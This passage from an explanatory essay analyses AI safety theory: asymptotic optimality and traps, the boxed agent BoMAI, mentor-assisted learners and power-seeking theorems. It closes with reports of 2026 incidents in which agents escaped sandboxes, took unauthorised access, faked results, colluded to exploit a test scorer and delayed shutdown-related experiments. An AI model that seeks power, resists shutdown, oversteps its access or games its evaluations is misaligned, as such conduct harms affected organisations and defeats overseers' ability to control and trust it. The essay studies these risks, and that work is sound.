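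If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a person that ability. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which need only act optimally on average. These agents may have opportunities to destroy themselves forever, as long as the opportunities don't keep occurring in a fixed share of the agent's time.

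The theorem does not give a time by which any agent will come to harm. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. An agent whose designers had ruled out the magical 51st press would have no reason to make it. Much of reinforcement learning goes further and assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this assumption is worse than most simplifications. Wrongly assuming that noise follows a bell curve often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse, but wrongly assuming that every mistake is reversible may make it fail catastrophically.

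The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous environment. No current AI system comes close to achieving it, and that shortfall is no reason for concern.

### The arithmetic of traps

A trap is a state from which an agent can never recover, whatever it later learns. An agent in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the standard excludes prospects the agent has already ruined.

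One might still hope that a learning agent becomes safe as its mistakes become rarer. Whether it does depends on how quickly they become rarer. Suppose that at step t an agent that has survived so far has a probability of 1/(t+1) of falling into a trap. Its chance of surviving T steps is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × (T/(T+1)) = 1/(T+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The risk per step tends to zero, and so does the chance of survival.

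If the risk at step t is instead 1/(t+1)², the chance of surviving that step is t(t+2)/(t+1)². After similar cancelling, the chance of surviving all T steps is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which tends to one half as T grows.

| Steps (T) | Survival if the risk is 1/(t+1) | Survival if the risk is 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Limit | 0 | 50% |

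If no single step is certain to be fatal, an agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the risks at each step add up to a finite total. A theorem that the agent's error rate tends to zero does not establish that this total is finite. Error rates in learning theory often fall in proportion to 1/√t or 1/t, and both have an infinite sum. If a fixed share of such errors were fatal, the agent would be certain to make a fatal one eventually.

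Even when the total is finite, most of the danger may come early. In the second case, half of the eventual risk comes from the first step. If a careful human chose the actions for the first 99 steps and then let the agent take over, its chance of surviving forever would rise from 50% to about 99%. In the first case, the same supervision would raise the chance of surviving to step T to 100/(T+1). That is 50% at step 199 but still tends to zero as T grows, so early supervision delays failure without making the agent safe.

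### A boxed agent that loses interest in the outside world

As the previous section described, an agent like AIXI would try to seize control of its own rewards. Such an agent becomes more dangerous as it learns about the world, because it also learns how to succeed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that becomes less dangerous as it learns. "Unambitious" here means that the agent has no incentive to seek power in the outside world.

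BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts for a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are 0.

BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and the episode's rewards are final by then. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to increase that reward.

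In some episodes a second person, called the mentor or human explorer, chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn from the mentor about the world and the mentor's policy. It then hands over control with a probability proportional to this expected information gain, capped at 1. The design uses a mentor because of the problem with curiosity. In an online discussion of the design, Cohen explained that an agent exploring by itself would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not "a weird cheat code".

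In all other episodes, BoMAI follows the best plan according to the world-model it considers most probable. In one possible world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the cell, so BoMAI can't tell from ordinary experience which is correct. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the cell.

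Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior, which is the probability that BoMAI gives to each world-model before it has any experience. Each world-model is a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other is available during episodes and has ℓ cells. A model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory during an episode start with less weight.

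A model in which the outside world is frozen during each episode can simulate all outside events after the episode ends, but one in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world, and thereby its current rewards, has to simulate those events during the episode. If this takes 20 extra cells and β is 1/2, this dangerous model starts with about a millionth of the weight of a harmless one that is otherwise equally simple.

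### What the boxed-agent theorem assumes and proves

The proofs rely on two explicit assumptions. The first is that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. This requires so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the algorithm. The second, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any world-model needs more memory during an episode than the true model does if it accurately predicts what happens to BoMAI but also gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument fails if the room is not secure.

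The first assumption is enough to prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, to within any chosen margin, and that it calls on the mentor with a probability that tends to zero. Adding the second gives the safety theorem:

lim_(β→0) P(after some episode i₀, every world-model that BoMAI acts on is benign) = 1

A world-model is benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The proof relies on BoMAI eventually rejecting models that mispredict its experience and, if β is small enough, probably also rejecting models that need more memory than the true one. To avoid rejection, a model that is not benign would have to be accurate without using more memory than the true one, and the Space Requirements Assumption rules that out.

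The theorem gives no estimate of i₀. The mentor's involvement has a finite bound, but the bound is of little practical use. If pᵢ is the probability of calling the mentor in episode i, the expected sum of pᵢ² over all episodes is at most a constant times BoMAI's initial uncertainty, divided by the prior probabilities of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Suppose β is 1/2 and the true environment needs 1,000 more cells than the smallest world-models. Its prior probability then contains a factor of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the bound contains a factor of more than 10³⁰⁰. Reducing β, which the safety theorem requires, makes the bound even larger.

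BoMAI could also need the mentor forever, even with a finite sum of squares. For example, pᵢ = i^(−0.6) is consistent with the theorem, and would mean about 630 episodes with the mentor in the first million and about 4,000 in the first hundred million. The total would keep growing without limit, although the mentor's share of episodes would fall.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about what happens before BoMAI becomes unambitious. They expect it to learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, it would learn this well before it understood that world in enough detail to make elaborate plans there. This argument about the order in which BoMAI learns things is plausible, but the limit theorem does not support it. Until i₀, safety depends on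 the sealed room and the mentor, and the agent might still have an incentive to get around them.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also ran a small empirical check of the Space Requirements Assumption in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They used ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its widest hidden layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a measure of the environment's size. The widths were 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four variables, 64 to 128 for tasks with six to eleven, and 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24 variables.

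Larger environments therefore tended to need larger networks, but this only weakly supports the assumption. Two tasks with the same number of variables needed networks that differed in size by a factor of four, and the width of a network that chooses actions is an indirect measure of the memory a world-model needs. The assumption compares an environment with a larger one that contains it, such as a room and the same room with the world around it. Cohen and colleagues found no data on that comparison, and they present the check mainly as evidence that researchers can test the assumption.

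### Christiano's objections

Before publishing the paper, Cohen posted a draft online as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for useful criticism. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made some of the most searching comments. The draft's prior penalised world-models for running slowly, whereas the published version's penalises them for using memory, but most of his objections apply to both.

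Christiano argued that safety in the limit is easier to obtain than the paper suggested. BoMAI's favoured world-model tends to lose weight whenever its prediction differs from the true model's, so a wrong model can mislead the agent only finitely many times. Suppose a dangerous model starts with a million times the weight of the true one and, whenever they disagree, gives half as much probability to what actually happens. After 20 disagreements, the true model has more weight. An agent with no special prior would therefore also eventually stop trying to corrupt its memory, which is all the theorem guarantees. This assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong first, which may not hold if each of those 20 disagreements is an attempt to seize power.

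Cohen replied that ordinary experience would never test the dangerous model, because that model agrees with the true one unless the agent tampers with its memory. Christiano answered that the weight the agent gives the model then does not matter, since the agent either acts on the model and so tests it, or never acts on it and does no harm. Cohen accepted this point about the theorem but defended the proof. He had wanted an agent that became benign without having to behave dangerously first. In his view, the real result is that BoMAI's off-policy predictions (its predictions about actions it does not take) become benign without ever being tested.

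Christiano remained unconvinced that the design achieved this stronger aim, since many things besides memory could cause similar trouble. Cohen had also considered letting the mentor control all the early episodes. He found that this could continue until BoMAI rejected the memory-based models, but not until it could accurately predict the results of its own actions, because it had to act to learn them. During that interval, BoMAI would be dangerous only if it was also mistaken about the world. Cohen could not think of a plausible example of this, but he gave that little weight because he had taken months to notice the problem with the memory cell.

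Christiano was right about what the theorem states, because an agent that learned from failed takeover attempts would also satisfy it. The proof adds that the prior can make BoMAI reject a dangerous model it has never acted on, but this depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. There is little evidence for that assumption.

Christiano's other main objection concerned competitiveness, which means how useful a system is compared with others that use similar resources. He argued that researchers who analyse safety in the limit should analyse competitiveness in the same limit. Otherwise, an algorithm might become safe only because it has become hopelessly inefficient, and researchers would learn little about practical systems. BoMAI evaluates every possible sequence of actions in an episode, which means about 10³⁰ evaluations for 100 steps with two options each. Christiano doubted that the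 result would be smarter than a simulated group of 10³⁰ people. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI's safety came from inefficiency. He expected later researchers to replace the exhaustive search with a practical one and check that it was still safe.

Christiano thought the larger problem was that BoMAI would give answers that look good to the operator but may not be good. Someone who relied on it could fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer no even if the operator was seriously ill, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end its rewards. Cohen replied that an unambitious agent lets its developers correct such mistakes and try again. Wei Dai was less sure, because a very persuasive agent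 might unintentionally give the operator harmful ideas that spread after the operator leaves the room.

The discussion also exposed a flaw in the draft that shows how little we can conclude about finite times from a result that holds in the limit. The draft penalised a world-model for running slowly, but not for the time it took to write the model down. Christiano pointed out that a model could therefore avoid the penalty by including a table of precomputed predictions for the first N episodes. He estimated that the penalty would have no effect until after BB(10¹²) episodes. BB(n), the busy beaver function, is roughly the longest time that a program of n bits can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any function that a program can compute. The flaw did not affect the theorem, but Cohen conceded that he had not noticed how bad the problem was at finite times, and he later replaced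 the prior.

### Learners that ask for help

Several later papers try to deal with traps directly by letting the agent ask a mentor for help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Like BoMAI, it does so more often when it expects to learn more, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, but Mentee plans over its whole future and does not need a sealed room.

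They tested a simplified version on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

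Mentee's guarantees still hold only in the limit and do not cover its overall safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it might generalise badly and enter a trap while trying to earn reward. Vanessa Kosoy had earlier proved a stronger result, in which the agent's total regret is finite. Her agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This works when there are finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. In a world where the same state rarely recurs, the agent could almost never act by itself.

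In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both tend to zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an ordinary learner could learn if catastrophe were impossible.

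Regret has to meet a stricter standard here than in most learning problems, where it usually only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round tends to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a regret of R then means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−R) times the mentor's. In the first trap example above, the regret relative to a perfectly safe mentor is only ln(T+1), or about 6.9 after 1,000 steps, but the agent's chance of survival is 0.1%. Even a constant regret of 0.7 would make the agent about half as likely as the mentor to survive.

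*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) aims for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret over a run tends to zero as runs get longer. Total regret can't fall during a run if the mentor is optimal, so an agent that will act for a million steps has to be more careful from the start than one that will act for a thousand. The basic method is for the agent to ask for help in any state that doesn't resemble one where it has already asked, and to act normally otherwise.

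This avoids the main fault of asymptotic optimality, since a catastrophe at any step counts against the agent. But it requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. The total number of questions can keep growing even as the rate of asking falls. If an agent asked T^0.8 questions in T steps, it would ask about 63,000 in a million steps and 16 million in a billion. The agent also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and two states that look alike may differ in a way that makes an action fatal in only one of them.

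The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with a probability of 90%, an agent with no regret has the same 90% chance of avoiding it. For tasks that no human can do safely, Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest using an existing AI agent that people trust but that is not very capable as the mentor, and letting Mentee learn to outperform it. The developers would then need some other reason to believe that the mentor was safe.

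## Do theorems about optimal policies predict what trained systems do?

The convergence theorems in the previous section are about agents that are still learning. Other theorems are about optimal policies, which earn the highest possible expected reward in a given environment. Training would produce such a policy if it succeeded completely. The best-known result is that optimal policies for most goals avoid shutdown and keep their options open.

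The idea behind this result, called instrumental convergence, is older than the mathematics. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things help an agent achieve almost any final goal. A switched-off robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so an agent with either goal has a reason to stay on. Money, energy, computing power and information are useful for similar reasons. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Critics replied that this projects human drives onto machines, which need not have any instinct for power.

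### What the 2021 theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a formal theory. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. Its action at each step determines the probabilities of the next state, and each state s gives a reward R(s). A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. As before, V* is the best expected reward still available, here from state s.

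They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. For example, if the agent receives a reward r at every step after the current one, V* − R(s) is γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor gives r.

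An end state is a state that an agent can never leave. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shutdown state is an end state and has a Power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move directly to any of k end states has a Power of k/(k + 1), because the agent can pick the one with the highest reward. That is 2/3 with two end states and 0.99 with 99.

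These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. If the agent were certain to have a reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown would have the greatest possible Power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a claim that did not rely on a particular assumption. They take a reward function and list every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. They say that "most reward functions" favour option A over option B if, for every starting function, at least as many rearrangements make A strictly better as make B strictly better. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.

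Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a simplified game of Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once or survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
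| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

In four of the six arrangements, the player does best by surviving. More generally, with one shutdown state and n other end states, each state has the highest reward equally often, so surviving is best in n/(n + 1) of the arrangements. With 99 other end states, the share is 99%.

The calculation assumes that the agent can reach every end state and maximizes only its average reward in the long run. The main theorem about end states also makes the second assumption, so it is a limit result, with γ equal to 1. Suppose shutdown gives a steady reward immediately, while another end state takes ten steps to reach and gives no reward on the way. If γ is 0.99, the second state's reward has to be about 11% higher than shutdown's for the agent to prefer it. If γ is 0.9, it has to be nearly three times as high.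 Turner and colleagues prove that Power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, but leave open whether the share of reward functions that make an action optimal does too.

The counting argument also applies to outcomes other than shutdown. With three outcomes, the agent avoids the cherry in four of the six arrangements, just as it avoids death in four. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot in a room tends not to end up idling at any particular spot. But the robot can pass through that spot on its way somewhere else, while an agent whose goal is to end up anywhere other than shutdown has to avoid shutdown altogether.

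They also conjecture, without proof, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that their count treats all arrangements alike, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others.

### From optimal to retargetable agents

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition that gives the same result. They treat a decision procedure as a function with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function its designers supply. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement of the setting turns any choice of A into a choice of B. If there are n such rearrangements, and they always produce different settings, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

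Agents that always pick the outcome with the highest reward, always pick the one with the lowest, or pick at random are all retargetable in this sense. An agent that picks death whatever its setting is not. So the earlier result requires only that the setting steers the agent and that more outcomes are available to an agent that survives, not that the agent is optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli then applied the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it do so. An algorithm that explores several rooms will train an agent to stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword in a later room, and to leave for the sword if the two rewards are swapped. They expect better training methods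 to be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can train an agent for many tasks. In their view, agents trained in 2022 already had an incentive to resist shutdown but weren't capable enough to do it, so training them was not dangerous.

In their example, the result also depends on whether one counts actions or outcomes. The agent has five possible first actions. Suppose that only one, climbing down a ladder, avoids death. If the setting steers which action the agent takes, most settings lead to one of the other four, and the agent dies. If it steers which final outcome the agent brings about, most settings lead to survival, because the agent can reach far more outcomes alive. The mathematics is valid in both cases. Predicting what a trained system will do requires knowing which description fits it, and the theorem does not show which one does. Turner and Tadepalli accept that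 retargetability over actions is less worrying, but they also think it is less useful.

They conjecture that the tendency to favour survival appears in finite time. If a decision procedure improves with each step of computation and approaches a limit that has this tendency, they expect that, under mild conditions, the procedure will have it too from some finite step T onwards. This would be an important link between optimal and real agents, but, as with other limit results, T could be arbitrarily large.

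### Ngo's objection and Turner's change of mind

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in an online discussion with Turner, arguing that researchers should not be thinking about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would probably involve being born with vast amounts of knowledge, but this does not help anyone predict what people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet that lists the right answer to every question, which he considered different from skill, although the two look alike in very simple environments.

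Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so it is worth knowing what the agents would do if training reached that policy. He argued that anyone who thinks a design is safe on realistic training runs but unsafe at the optimum should be able to explain why. He added that the optimal case is a sensible first step because it is easier to analyse.

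He conceded that the convergence proofs he had in mind cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate estimate for every state and which nobody uses for serious applications. The standard proofs also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A screen of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, so no agent could visit them all even once. The requirement to try everything also led asymptotically optimal agents to destroy themselves. Modern systems use neural networks, which generalise from the states they have visited, and Ngo pointed out that almost none of the interesting proofs apply to them.

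Another of Turner's replies is stronger, because it does not depend on convergence. He could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, to avoid shutdown, a capable agent only needs to notice one plan that serves its goal better than being switched off, even if that plan is not the best possible. This is a good argument about agents that already have goals and plan how to achieve them.

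Ngo's other main point was that training may not produce such agents. The goals a network learns may have little in common with the reward function its developers used. For example, training might be good at producing networks that follow rules but bad at producing ones that plan for distant outcomes. Networks trained on almost any reward function could then perform well without seeking power.

Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him was a serious error that had made Turner's own work much less useful. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he had already called maximising an objective an unnatural way to think about aligning advanced AI. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives one reason. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent has never pressed its own reward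 button, reward has never strengthened the thought of pressing it, so the agent may have no tendency to seek the button out. Turner adds that a learning algorithm that guaranteed its reward would become an agent's goal could force a person to become a drug addict. In fact, a person who foresees a drug's effect can decline to try it.

This argument is weaker for systems that choose plans by explicitly calculating how well each will score, as many game-playing programs do. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that have internal goals and plan to achieve them, and he considers the 2022 paper much more relevant to real training than the 2021 one. But anyone using the theorems to predict a trained system's behavior would now mainly have to establish the link between the reward function and the agent's goals, which the 2021 paper assumed.

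### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the theorems from another direction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals |
| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power |
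| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would pursue it to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity |

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he likes being paid, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people would want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI agents would care too little about the consequences to restrain themselves in this way, and Thorstad gives three reasons why the theorems don't show this.

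Thorstad calls the first problem "premise shifting". The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, because people could not simply switch it off, but the theorems do not show that agents will try. An agent could seek power in the formula's sense because it wants to be in the best position to save whales. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

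The second challenge is that the threat may not be durable, meaning that designers could easily remove it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has m end states and there are n others, the best end state lies outside Dreamland in only n/(n + m) of the arrangements. With n = 99, this fraction changes with m as follows.

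| Harmless end states (m) | Share of arrangements in which the best state lies elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 99% |
| 11 | 90% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 9,801 | 1% |

A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to make agents safe. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If 9,801 states can count as one, we can't infer what an agent is likely to do from the number of states on each side. So the 99% in the first row was not a probability that a real system would resist shutdown, either.

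The third challenge is that an agent maximises its own values, so what it would do if those values were rearranged has no direct bearing on what it will do. The theorems could still matter if training might easily have given the agent the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three of the four are crimes, so a crime has the highest value in 75% of the rearrangements, but he is no more likely to commit one. The same might be true of an AI system that has some ability to learn values and is trained in reasonable environments.

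Turner (2022) had drawn the conclusion that this challenge rules out. He wrote in his doctoral thesis that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. This inference requires assuming that training picks goals roughly at random.

But training may also make shutdown avoidance more common than a random choice would. Developers reward agents for doing useful work, and nearly all useful work requires an agent to be running. An agent that earns a point for every parcel it sorts will earn more the longer it stays on. Thorstad is right that counting arrangements cannot establish how likely trained agents are to avoid shutdown, but that leaves the risk unknown rather than low.

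He offers some evidence that it is low. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that most examples of AI systems learning badly wrong goals involve very simple systems, which lack this kind of understanding. The model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act, because a system can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else when working towards a goal.

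### A defence that does not count arrangements

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which raised five challenges instead of three. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that most goals would lead an agent to want power, but that the idea may not be very useful for prediction.

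Tarsney represents each situation by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In his simplest definition, situation X gives an agent more power than situation Y if X offers every lottery that Y does and at least one more. No agent that maximises expected utility can do worse in X, whatever its goals, and some will do better. In a stronger version, X extends the lotteries available in Y in every direction, so every expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers X.

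Survival usually counts as more power by the first definition, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and have almost the same effect on the world as if it were switched off. Free information also counts as more power, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. These conclusions don't depend on how many states the model contains, so they avoid the trouble with Dreamland. If Dreamland contains outcomes that the agent can't obtain elsewhere, neither option's outcomes include all of the other's, and the definition doesn't rank them.

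This definition also fails to rank most real choices, since nearly every action closes off some possibilities. Tarsney tried a looser definition that allows outcomes to be relabelled, as Turner and colleagues do. With it, he could prove only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. He also showed that no definition of power that works for arbitrary goals can rank every pair of options.

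He finds the idea more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so it can get anything that any other situation offers. But as with reward hijacking, trying to seize power is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds the share of the best outcome that the agent could get by cooperating with people.

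Developers can partly influence both numbers. Safeguards lower the chance of success, while alignment or favourable treatment can raise the value of cooperation. A theorem about nearly all goals does not give either number, so developers would need evidence about specific systems to estimate them.

### What systems did in 2026

The power-seeking theorems are about how behaviour varies across goals, so a shutdown experiment on one model does not directly test them. A better test would place many agents with different goals in the same environment and count how many avoid shutdown. Researchers would also need to attempt shutdown both before and after a task is finished. An agent that resists only before finishing is probably protecting the task, whereas one that resists in both cases may value staying on more generally. For resource-seeking, the equivalent test is to offer money or computing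 power that is no use for the task.

Most evidence from real use is less clear-cut. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents left their test environments, gave themselves unauthorised access, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

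Access is a kind of power, so these incidents show that current agents sometimes seek power without permission. They do not show how common this is, because a list of incidents leaves out the times when agents behaved well. They also do not show that the agents wanted access for its own sake or for any purpose beyond the task.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research then investigated the agents' reasoning. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

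Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to solve honestly. They found ways to fake solutions, tried to get the scorer to accept them, and divided the work of learning how to exploit the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face became part of that research.

This fits instrumental convergence quite well, at least for information. The agents did not need to value knowledge of the scorer for its own sake, because it helped them get a better score. Their behavior on the impossible tests also fits the reasoning about risk, since an agent that cares only about its score will prefer any cheating that might work to honest work that has no chance of success. But this prediction follows from the particular goal the agents seem to have had and the obstacles they faced, without any need to count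 rearranged reward functions.

The incident also bears on Turner's claim that reward need not become an agent's target. These agents reasoned about the scorer at length and tried to manipulate it, much as the analysis of AIXI would suggest. However, OpenAI had given them the task of passing the tests, so their interest in the scorer may have come from that task and not from a general desire for reward acquired in training.

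The evidence on self-preservation is more surprising, given a simple reading of the shutdown theorem. Some agents described themselves as "sacrificing" themselves for the benefit of the "swarm", and one tried to delay before agreeing to an experiment that would make it fail individually. The theorem treats shutdown as the end of an agent's influence. But if other agents will carry on with the same goal, an agent may serve that goal better by giving itself up. Its survival is then useful only while no other agent can do the job, so a willingness to accept shutdown is not good evidence that a group of agents is harmless.

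Observers disagree about how much the incident shows. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the incident is "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought likely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

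In Thorstad's terms, the incident is strong evidence for goal pursuit. The agents broke into a company that had nothing to do with their task to get access and information, and they were advanced language models, not the simple systems that he considers most prone to learning bad goals. The incident is much weaker evidence for catastrophic goal pursuit, because agents that do this to improve their test scores may have no interest in controlling humanity. Cotra's worry does not depend on such an interest, though. Agents that cooperate on a large scale and ignore legal limits could do far more damage with a more ambitious goal or greater abilities.

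The finding about motives is uncertain. The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific cases of it lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have detected any. Before publishing these findings, METR had called for independent investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, partly to test whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

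## Can a guarantee that holds in the limit support an alignment method?

The power-seeking theorems describe what agents would do if training succeeded completely. Some alignment researchers hope to use this kind of reasoning to design a training process that would make a system honest if it succeeded. A proof about such a process can support part of the case that a system is safe, but developers would still have to show that real training comes close enough to success and that the remaining errors do no serious harm.

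### Why UK AISI wants asymptotic guarantees

In May 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI set out an approach that combines asymptotic guarantees, which assume enough resources for training, with evidence that real training converges. The team worries that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety and that full formal verification may be too hard. Full verification would mean proving that a particular model obeys a specification on every input, for example that it never writes code with a hidden backdoor (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*). An asymptotic guarantee is a middle way, because the proof is about the training process and experiments only have to show that the process has converged.

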